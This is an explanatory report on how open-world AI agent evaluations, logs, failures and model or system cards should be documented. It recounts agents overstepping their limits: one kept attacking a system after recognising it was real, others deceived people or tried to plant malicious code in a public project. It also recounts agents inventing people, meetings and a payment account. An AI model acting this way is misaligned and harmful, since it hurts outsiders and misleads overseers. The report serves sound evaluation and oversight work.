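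Evaluators can sometimes put numbers on these choices by recalculating the result under a different one. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months. It then left out one model at a time and found that the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. When no such calculation is possible, evaluators should describe the uncertainty in words specific enough for a reader to act on. For the invented street-party permit, with some further invented details, the report might say:

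| Source of uncertainty | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Changing setting | "The city may have changed its forms since May 2026. A later run would be a different test." |
| Answers online | "The agent found a resident's blog post that listed the required documents. We don't know whether it would have succeeded without it." |
| Choice of task | "The whole process was online. We expect less success where an office requires phone calls or visits." |
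| Judgment in scoring | "We counted the permit as a success although the agent gave the wrong number of guests. Under a stricter rule, this run failed." |

### Whether to print an interval for so few runs

One objection to such intervals is that they give false precision. "2.5% to 100%" adds almost nothing to "one success in one run", though it looks like a measurement. It also assumes that runs are independent, which may be wrong, and readers may think it covers every source of uncertainty. If the evaluators only want to show that something is possible, they aren't trying to measure the success rate.

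But readers who see no interval tend to assume one, usually too narrow. They take one success to mean that the agent is reliable, and three failures to mean that it can't do the task. Stating the 71% upper limit corrects the second mistake more effectively than a general warning about small samples. A wide interval can also rule something out. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on AI alignment and found none whose central claim had been independently verified. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie argues that even the upper limit shows that independent verification isn't common. The reasoning is sound, though the conclusion depends on a pilot sample coded by one person.

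The case for reporting intervals is stronger, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends them for almost all evaluations. Evaluators should always give the raw counts. They should add an interval whenever they claim how often an agent succeeds, compare two agents, or treat failures as evidence that an agent can't do something. Whole percentages are precise enough for most intervals, and evaluators should state their assumptions next to the numbers. If an agent succeeded once and the result is used only to support an upper-bound claim, a sentence is enough: "The agent succeeded in its only full attempt, so it can do this task, but we don't know how often it would succeed."

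## How should failures and side effects be found and reported?

A run that counts as a success may contain serious failures, and two failed runs with the same score may do very different amounts of damage. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare two coding agents that score zero, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deletes an entire branch of a project's code.

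Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer. They studied logs from 13 models, beginning with tasks that agents almost always failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Language models compared the logs with the official answers, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. They found that half of the tasks were faulty. The official answer contradicted the airline's policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in another eight.

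Removing the faulty tasks raised average pass^5 (the rate of succeeding five times out of five) from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents consistently passed only about 2% of the faulty tasks. But the result depends heavily on the hand checks, because the researchers looked for faults among tasks that agents failed, and removing hard tasks mistaken for faulty ones would also raise the score.

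The logs also revealed a weakness that did not show up in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for an exception to company policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar.

How an agent reaches its result matters too, though some people object that only outcomes matter in the real world. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut that worked once may fail after a small change. In open-world evaluations, what the agent does along the way can also affect real people during the test itself.

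### From a log to a finding

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a procedure that researchers at several evaluation organisations now use in some form. In their running example, they wanted to know whether something other than a lack of ability explained why models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges.

Analysts begin by writing down what they want to learn, since that determines which parts of the log they need. To decide whether an agent cheated, for example, they need every instruction it received. They then put the logs in a searchable database with the model, task and score of each run. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs from theirs. That suits a comparison of finished runs, but in an open-world evaluation it may delete the crash or abandoned attempt that readers most need to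 know about.

The third step is to read some logs. The guide recommends sampling runs of different lengths and scores, including runs that reached the token limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. In the example, agents had declined some steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways.

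Analysts next turn the broad question into behaviours that someone else could recognise. Dubois and colleagues settled on four categories:

- No refusal: the agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
- Partial refusal: it objects but makes meaningful progress.
- Indirect refusal: it avoids the task without openly refusing.
- Critical refusal: it keeps refusing and never tries.

The fifth step is to build a scanner, which can be anything from a word search to a language model that applies written criteria. Some model-based scanners start solving the task instead of grading it, and some report content that isn't in the log. It helps to make the scanner explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict and cite the passage it relies on.

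People then label a sample of logs, ideally without seeing the scanner's results, and compare their labels with the scanner's to measure precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the scanner flags). The sample must include logs the scanner did not flag, because recall can't be estimated from flagged logs alone. In the example, the researchers found at this stage that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they widened their definition of indirect refusal to include this behavior.

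Dubois and colleagues report 99.0% accuracy across the four categories, but it is hard to tell what that figure describes. They name GPT-5 as the scanner and then give the score for Sonnet 4. They also say they labelled a quarter of their dataset, which would be about 312 of the 1,247 logs they mention, but give the number as 400. The method is still sound. A report that uses it should give the scanner's exact version, the number of labelled logs and who labelled them.

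The last step is to use the results. Kirgis and colleagues advise first counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and in failed runs. If nearly all the cheating happened in failed runs, it barely inflated the success rate, though it may still be a safety problem.

### Why the search is never complete

The logs of a long task can run to several hundred million tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens, at roughly three words for every four tokens. Evaluators therefore depend on scanners, which find only the kinds of behaviour that someone thought to look for. Scanners also tend to miss things in the middle of long texts, and there are few examples of rare behaviours to check them against.

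Judge models can be too lenient as well. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two models assessed how safely agents had behaved in tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the annotators in most of the nine languages. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, so a model can be a competent grader even if it is an unreliable agent. Their argument is plausible for open refusals, but less so for subtle deception.

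Evaluators can estimate how many failures a scanner missed by reading a random sample of the passages it didn't flag. Suppose a scanner divides a log into 10,000 passages and flags 40, of which 30 are real failures. The evaluators then read 200 random passages from the 9,960 unflagged ones and find one more failure. At that rate, the unflagged passages contain about 50 failures, so the scanner found only 30 out of about 80, a recall of 38%. Even if the 200 passages had contained no failures, the upper end of the exact 95% interval would still be about 180 failures in the rest.

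A statement of coverage should therefore include:

- the number of runs and tokens in the logs, and any parts that are missing, such as hidden reasoning or the work of subagents
- how much people read in full, and how they chose it
- which behaviours the scanners looked for, with their precision and recall
- how many unflagged passages people checked, and what they found
- whether anyone outside the team has examined the logs

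"We found no other failures" means little without these details.

### What to record about each failure

A useful failure entry states what happened, how often, at what stage, whether the agent recovered or reported it, how serious it was, and its likely cause. "How often" needs a denominator, such as the number of runs or of customers served. The likely cause should come with the evidence for it, because readers will draw different conclusions from different kinds of failure:

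- Capability: the agent tried but couldn't do what was needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck for nearly 80 hours in one part of Pokémon Red, a game that, according to Kapoor and colleagues, most children can finish in about 25.
- Judgment: the agent could have chosen better with what it knew, like the research agents that stopped exploring with days and money left.
- Honesty: the agent told someone something that its log contradicts or gives it no reason to believe.
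- Infrastructure: the tools or the environment broke. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, UK AISI reports, two models ran into virtual machine bugs in 13–40% of the tasks they failed.

Failures of honesty are the hardest to classify because a model may invent a detail without any sign that it means to deceive. Evaluators should quote what the agent told people, show what information it had at the time, and leave its intent open unless its visible reasoning makes the intent clear. If a failure has several causes, its entry should list them all.

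### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*, covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

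Claudius lost money. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. It agreed to get rid of discount codes but brought them back within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later explained its behaviour by citing a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, and admitting this is more useful to readers than offering a confident guess.

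The account is candid, but it consists largely of anecdotes. An entry for one of the failures shows how much is missing:

| Field | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| What happened | Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up |
| How often | "For a time", with no number of customers or payments |
| Stage | During the first phase, with no date |
| Recovered or reported | It stopped, but Anthropic doesn't say who noticed the mistake |
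| Severity | No figure for lost payments |
| Likely cause | None given for this failure |

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools and new shops in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated". Kapoor and colleagues summarise this as a profit every week, which is a stronger claim.

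Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the business the full price of an item. Seymour also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic discloses all this and concludes that the business may have improved despite its manager. It credits much of the progress to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts throughout, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed.

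The agents still showed poor judgment in the second phase. They were ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee warned them. Claudius also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Wall Street Journal reporters got the system to give everything away when Anthropic let them test it.

### AI Village

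AI Digest has run AI Village since April 2025. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as organising a real event, designing word games or finding subscribers for a newsletter. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agents of 2025 repeatedly made things up, misjudged their own success and got stuck in unproductive loops, and that agents from late in the year did notably better. They describe the kinds of failure but give no rates, so a reader can't tell how large the improvement was. A simple count of failures per month wouldn't measure the improvement either, because new models joined over time and the goals changed. The evaluators would have to give old and new agents the same goal.

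The two projects exposed outsiders to very different risks. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius had an email tool that couldn't send real messages, and its customers were Anthropic employees. Agents in AI Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails to people who had never agreed to take part. The summary doesn't include the number that arrived. In a third phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs has given an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the power to hire people, so its mistakes can affect someone's job.

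### Harm to outsiders

Evaluators should report harm to outsiders separately, whatever caused it. An agent may cause such harm while performing its task well, so a list of reasons why runs failed could leave it out. This part of the report should also include near misses, particularly when only a stranger's caution prevented damage.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions.

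The overall rate, 8% of runs, hides large differences between the seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages don't estimate how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used material an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by the intended route, but UK AISI adds that agents sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions. It can't yet say when they understood that their actions were real.

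Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. The company found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests should have had no internet access, and Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without it, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open.

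Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open connection was an infrastructure failure, but in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real system and carried on. A later research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Reporting only one cause would hide this difference, and a developer has an incentive to choose the cause that makes its model look better.

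"Three organisations" is also a narrow count. In one incident, the agent published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and Anthropic links only one of them to an affected organisation. Anthropic notified the service that had hosted the software, but it doesn't mention the owners of the other 14 systems.

### Detection and notice

The two accounts give enough dates to show how long the activity went unnoticed:

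| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known activity | 25 July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Discovery | 28 July | 23–24 July |
| Means of discovery | General security monitoring | Review of old logs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident |
| Notice to those affected | GitHub before publication, other dates not given | 27 July |
| Public account | August | 30 July |

UK AISI contained the incident within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. A report should give both intervals, because the first reflects how well the team responded and the second how well it monitored the run. It should also state what monitoring took place during the run and whether it could block actions or only record them. Neither organisation had live monitoring designed to catch this behaviour, and both say it would have helped. Kapoor and colleagues suggest having a second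 agent watch the first and flag problems as they occur. Evaluators should report the error rates of such a monitor, as they would for a scanner.

People whose systems an agent has entered need to know at once, even if the evaluators can't yet explain what happened. They have to change passwords and check for damage, and they may have no idea that anything is wrong. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected the activity. A first notice can be short, but it should list what the agent accessed or sent, when, from which accounts or addresses, what it may have left behind, and whom to contact. Authorities may need to know just as quickly. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed several on the day of the discovery, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The CRUX team also notified Apple early, but to warn of possible future spam rather than to report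 harm already done.

The model's developer also needs a report that its engineers can act on. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* describes a standard AI Flaw Report that they and 32 co-authors proposed in 2025. The report identifies the system and gives the time, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, the policies it violates, and tags that help set priorities. For harmful outputs, it should also include statistics on how often they occur. Because a flaw in one model often affects others, the proposal includes a central body to pass each report to everyone concerned.

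The form would suit a flaw such as a model's tendency to invent contact details, but it needs changes for open-world incidents. Evaluators often can't reproduce these incidents, so they should attach the relevant part of the log instead. The form is also meant for people who can fix the system. Victims mainly need to know what happened to their own data, so one document can't serve both groups well.

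Public incident databases help later readers find a case, but they are a poor substitute for the evaluators' own account. For example, an AI system wrote the summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and the OECD warns readers not to treat the content of its incident monitor as its official view.

### Publishing the logs

The CRUX team released its logs so that outsiders could look for anything it had missed. But logs from open-world runs may contain passwords, private messages from strangers or a working attack method. Published logs can also end up in training data and spoil later tests. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript from its three incidents and held back the others for now to protect the affected organisations.

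Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. This is a reasonable compromise for dangerous material, but it should not become an excuse to withhold everything. Most of what an agent does while building a breathing app or stocking a fridge is harmless, and evaluators can publish those logs once they have removed names and credentials. They should mark each cut and say what kind of material they removed, so that readers don't mistake a gap in the log for a period in which nothing happened. If a removed passage contains a failure, the report still needs to include that failure, even if it can describe it only in general terms.

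## How do these reports relate to model cards and system cards?

Many people will see the result of an open-world evaluation as a line or two in a model card or system card that a developer publishes with a new model, and few will read the agent's log. A model card describes a trained model, a system card describes a model together with its safeguards and tools, and an evaluation report describes a single test. Because the three overlap, the writers of each may assume that a fact appears in another, and the fact may appear in none of them.

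### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model they release. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women, and these errors had come to light only after the systems were in use. The proposed card has nine sections:

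1. Model details: who developed it and when, its version and type, its licence, and whom to contact.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid.
3. Factors: groups of people, instruments and environments that may affect performance.
4. Metrics: the performance measures and decision thresholds.
5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the results, and why the developer chose them.
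6. Training data: the same details where possible, or at least a minimal description.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations, such as age and sex together.
8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

Mitchell and colleagues' two worked examples are a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Each gives one answer per input, so a developer can measure its error rates on thousands of labelled examples. Neither has a scaffold or budget, and nobody intervenes while it runs. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers may adapt the template's sections, so a developer could add an open-world result to the quantitative analyses. But the template has no entry for how often people intervened.

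### System cards

The term "system card" comes from social media. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (February 2022) presented a pilot card for the system that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Meta documented the whole system because a model's output may feed into a wider product or other models, and people feel the effects of the combination. It later released 22 system cards on ranking in Facebook and Instagram. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept and the argument behind it, that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product.

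Meta wrote its system cards to help ordinary users understand why they see a particular post. OpenAI used the same name for something closer to a safety report. The *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) describes how OpenAI prepared an image generator for release, including attacks by outside experts, evaluations of the main risks, and measures to reduce them. Some of the measures OpenAI lists are outside the image model, such as ChatGPT's refusals to write certain image prompts and separate classifiers that check prompts, so someone who tested only the image model would miss them.

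Today readers can tell little about a document's contents from whether it is called a model card or a system card. Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards, while Google, Meta and xAI have published safety results for their large models in documents called model cards. Readers should check whether the results apply to the model alone or to the product with its safeguards on.

Model cards and system cards can both inform outsiders who have no access to the model, without revealing enough for a competitor to copy it. The workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) list this as an advantage of system cards, but warn that outsiders can find the results hard to verify.

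### Two system cards, same questions

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked into one part of that difficulty, which is whether a reader can tell what system a card's results describe. Their findings allow a comparison of OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025) with Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 (2026):

| Question | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the card? | 40 pages | Over 200 pages |
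| What name does it give the tested model? | "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", labels that can cover several versions | A fixed version, which Anthropic says is the one it released |
| Do all the figures describe that version? | A reader can't tell | No, some are the highest result from several internal versions |
| Does it compare models? | Yes, several GPT-5 variants | Yes, earlier Opus models |
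| Can outsiders confirm that customers get the tested model? | No | No |

Anthropic's card is clearer about the configuration, with an exception that matters for long tasks. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are maxima across several versions of the model, including some without safeguards. Testing several versions, like making several attempts, raises the chance of at least one success. A maximum is reasonable for an upper-bound claim about danger, since a developer wants to know the worst its models might do, but it is a poor estimate of how the model customers get will perform.

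The comparison covers only part of what an open-world result needs. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard has no questions about verifiers, human help or failures within a run, so a developer could score well on it and still report a long run badly. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating, and readers could miss this if a system card gave only the figure. The card would also need to state the counting rule and METR's caveats next to the estimate, and link to the full account.

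### Is the tested model the one in use?

A silent update is a change to a system in use that materially affects its behaviour and that the provider doesn't disclose. The provider may alter the model itself, the standing instructions it receives, a safety classifier, or the rule that decides which model handles a request. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions about such changes, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary access to the providers' APIs around May 2026. These are their most relevant results:

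| Practice | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Uses model names with versions or dates | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a name that stays fixed to one version | 5 |
| States which version each changeable name points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that its API serves the evaluated model | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 |

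No provider passed the central test, because even when an API returns a dated model name, a customer has to trust that the model, instructions and classifiers behind it are the ones the developer tested.

This doesn't show that any provider swapped one model for another, and Abraham and Bucknall stress that they measured disclosure, not conduct. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence without rescoring the providers. At least one error remains, because the number of providers that document behaviour changes is four in the text but three in the score beside it. The zeros are more reliable than the totals because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

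Abraham and Bucknall also found evidence that better identification is feasible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents. They say an evaluator who records this code can later verify that the model is bit-for-bit identical.

The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. An agent might therefore fail a task on Azure that it could finish through OpenAI, even though the reports on both runs would list the same model.

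### Versions and dates

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a version number on every model card so that readers could compare models, match known bugs to the right version and see whether they had the latest one. Dates also matter when a provider can replace a model without changing its name. DeepSeek, for example, documented ten releases of the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months.

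A provider could even update the model during a long run. Besides the dates, evaluators should record the model name they requested, the name the API returned and the company that hosted the model. They could also give the model the same short set of prompts at the start and end of the run. A marked change in the answers would suggest an update, though similar answers wouldn't rule one out. Testing through a consumer chatbot makes this harder, because none of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version its chatbot uses.

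Cards need their own version numbers and dates. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting, and anyone who quoted the earlier figure needs a way to learn of the correction. If a developer overwrites a card without listing the changes, readers who find two different figures can't tell which one to use.

It is less clear when a developer should have to issue a new version of a card. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

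- A large change in capabilities, or in what the model refuses to do, would require a new evaluation.
- A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component, such as a classifier or the standing instructions, would require a logged notice.

They offer their numerical thresholds only as examples and admit that a developer could keep its model's results on the reference tests steady while the model changed elsewhere. The third trigger would help open-world evaluators most, since a new classifier or tool can change a long run even when the model stays the same.

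### EvalCards

Two groups have designed formats specifically for evaluation results. For *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers and grouped the problems they found under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. They object that model cards don't require developers to link each claimed capability to a benchmark, a prompting method and a metric, and that they have no dedicated place for safety tests.

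The preliminary EvalCard is a single table, with footnotes, covering the input and output types and languages tested, capability results, safety results, and third-party risk assessments. For each capability, it gives the benchmark and metric, and separates zero-shot results, where the prompt included no worked examples, from results with other prompting.

The researchers filled in the card for three models using what the developers had published. Qwen's announcement said training had covered 119 languages but not which ones the company had tested, so the researchers identified 63 from the benchmarks it cited. For OLMo 2, they found one safety score averaged over six datasets, so readers can't see from it how the model did on any particular risk. Google's announcement of Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned an internal safety review but gave no findings.

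The exercise also showed that some entries in the form are ambiguous. When Dhar and colleagues couldn't tell how a developer had prompted its model, they put the score under "alternative prompting", so that column mixes known methods with unknown ones. "N.A" can likewise mean that the developer published nothing or that the cell doesn't apply. A form for open-world results should separate missing information from other answers, so that readers can tell "no interventions" from "interventions not recorded".

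Dhar and colleagues want every report to come with a way to challenge it, including a submission form, a named team and deadlines for a response. This is the part of the framework that best suits open-world evaluations. Critics can rarely repeat an open-world run, so the evaluators' replies to objections become part of the evidence.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers published results and shows readers what is missing, so it differs from model cards and system cards despite the similar name. The team based the design on a review of 52 papers and on interviews (ten according to the abstract, twelve according to the main text). They applied the software to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the main text).

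The software first works out what each score refers to. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, for example, turns out to concern accuracy on the advanced problems in a version called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The software then computes four signals:

| Signal | What a reader learns | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the report includes the basic settings for a rerun | 96.5% of results lack at least one |
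| Completeness | How many of 28 fields have an entry for this benchmark | The median is 10.7% |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and the benchmark's known risks | Only one party reported 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or organisations agree | In 51.9% of 181 comparisons between organisations, scores differed by more than the 5% threshold |

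For benchmarks that test agents, the fields for the evaluation plan and its limits were empty in every case. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of those fields.

Some of these figures may make reporting practices look worse than they are. A median of 10.7% means three fields out of 28, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks were matched to a description produced by a program that extracts such details from papers and websites. On GPT-5's page, benchmarks with a description scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%. The median therefore partly reflects how many benchmarks the program had covered, and is a weaker measure of how well their creators documented them. The empty fields for agent tests may have a similar cause.

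The disagreement rate also depends on which pairings are counted. Only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairings that more than one party reported showed a gap above the threshold. Some gaps may be false, since the software identified the right benchmark in only 77.4% of a hand-checked sample and could have merged different tests. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it measures only documentation.

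### Fitting a single run into a benchmark form

The App Store experiment tests both formats well because much of its value is in the details. On an EvalCard, the researchers could enter the capability and the result. They would have to leave the benchmark blank and choose between two prompting columns that mean little for an agent working for ten days. The five interventions, the $1,000 and the invented phone number would go in the footnotes. Dhar and colleagues suggest adding computing cost in a later version, but the card would still need a place for human help.

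The four signals of the other format would work unevenly:

| Signal | For the App Store experiment |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could show no missing settings, although nobody can repeat Apple's review |
| Completeness | Would ask for the size and format of a dataset that doesn't exist |
| Provenance | Would correctly show that people outside Anthropic reported the result |
| Comparability | Would stay empty until somebody reported the same test again |

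Reuel and colleagues exclude most decisions made during an evaluation, such as commitments made before the run, pilot runs and changes partway through. They argue that evaluators seldom publish these, and that forms requiring extra work have not been widely adopted. Excluding these decisions is sensible for software that processes 100,000 scores, but in an open-world evaluation, a dry run or a restart may determine what the result means.

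Model cards and system cards can still serve as an index to open-world evaluation reports. An entry with the model version, the evaluator, the date, the result and a link to the full report would help people find evaluations they would otherwise miss. The entry would need a label such as "single run", so that nobody ranks the result alongside benchmark averages.

### Where each item belongs

A workable division gives each fact one full account and lets the other documents summarise it:

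| Item | Model card | System card | Evaluation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and intended uses | Full account | Link | Anything that may have helped with this task |
| Model version | Each released version, with dates | The version customers get, and since when | The version tested, with the dates of the run |
| Safeguards, tools and scaffold | Link | Full account of the product | Those in place during the run |
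| Claim and construct | Link | One sentence | Full account, with the reason for choosing the task |
| Verifier | The metrics for benchmark scores | Who or what judged success | Standards, error rates and ties to the developer |
| Limits, costs and human help | Link | Totals | Itemised record |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for benchmark scores | Number of runs, and whether the claim is "can" or "usually does" | Result of every run, including abandoned ones |
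| Failures and side effects | Known weaknesses of the model | Serious cases, and what the developer changed | All known cases, search methods and logs |
| Corrections | Dated list | Dated list | Dated list |

The invented street-party permit, with a few more invented details, shows how short the system card's share can be:

> An agent using Model M (version 2026-05-04) and Scaffold S (version 2.3) obtained a street-party permit from a city office in its only full run, from 11 to 29 May 2026. The provider's normal safeguards were on. A person approved one login, and model use cost $40. The agent gave the wrong number of guests, and the office did not notice. We don't know how often the agent would succeed. Customers get the same model version but not Scaffold S. The full report is at [link].

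Evaluation reports and system cards should link to specific versions of each other. An evaluation report should identify the system card that applied at the time of the run, because the current card may describe different safeguards. The system card should link to the report even if outsiders wrote it, and the developer should add links to reports that appear after the launch. The links should also be easy to find. Dhar and colleagues suggest placing them in the model's online repository or, for a commercial model, in the API documentation and customer dashboard.

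There are good reasons to combine everything in one document. To fill in their card for Gemini Flash 2.0, Dhar and colleagues had to combine information from a blog post and developer documentation, and for OLMo 2 they had to search through tables in the paper and its appendix. Each extra document is one more that can disappear. Separate documents also make it easier to advertise a success in the card and disclose the interventions only in a report that few people open.

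But the documents have different authors and lifespans. The developer publishes the system card, so independent evaluators whose findings appear only there depend on the developer to include them in full. The developer must also update the card whenever the product changes, whereas a report on a finished run should change only to correct mistakes. Length is also a problem, since Anthropic's card already exceeds 200 pages and the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that people in their field have little time to work through technical details.

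These reports are better kept separate from model cards and system cards, provided that any card that includes a result also includes its caveats. For example, a developer that reports in its system card that an agent got a permit also has room to report that the agent made one attempt, had help and gave a wrong number.

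## Which standards and laws ask for such reports?

The advice written specifically for open-world evaluations is voluntary. It comes mainly from the CRUX paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who make six recommendations that they call preliminary. Several broader standards ask for some of the same information, but they were written mostly with benchmarks in mind. The laws apply to large AI developers and leave many details of a test to them.

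### The six CRUX recommendations

1. Specify the construct: state which capability the evaluation measures and what claims follow from a successful run.
2. Document interventions: let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did so.
3. Analyse and release the logs: treat the analysis as a main result, and publish the logs so that others can check it.
4. Monitor in real time: have, for example, a second agent flag anomalies as they occur.
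5. Do dry runs first: try out the scaffold, the criteria for success and the infrastructure before the main run.
6. Report cost: treat it as being as important as capability.

The fourth and fifth concern how to run an evaluation, so a report can only say whether the evaluators followed them.

None of the six recommendations covers who or what judged success, which exact configuration the evaluators tested, or how many runs they did. An evaluator could follow all six and still leave out the model version. Kapoor and colleagues give much of this information about their own experiment, and elsewhere in the paper they recommend reporting success per dollar or pass@k. They base their advice on one experiment and a survey, and describe their discussion as "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive".

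### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. It sets out what a developer should disclose when it tests whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Most of its authors work at METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute GovAI or Stanford University. The authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is voluntary, and its first version covers only benchmarks. Its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields, such as cybersecurity.

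They wrote it because developers often omit basic facts about their tests. Some report that a model scored above the human average without saying how expert those humans were. Others give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which understates how dangerous it would be if someone bypassed them. A developer may also change a published test. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into one with open-ended questions. Such changes can improve a test, but readers can't interpret the score unless the report describes them.

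The summary checklist has 28 questions in six groups, some of them alternatives:

| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat in question, which results would rule the capability in or out, and one example item with a response |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of items, how the grading criteria came about, who or what graded, and how well graders agreed |
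| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities |
| Model performance | Representative statistics, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
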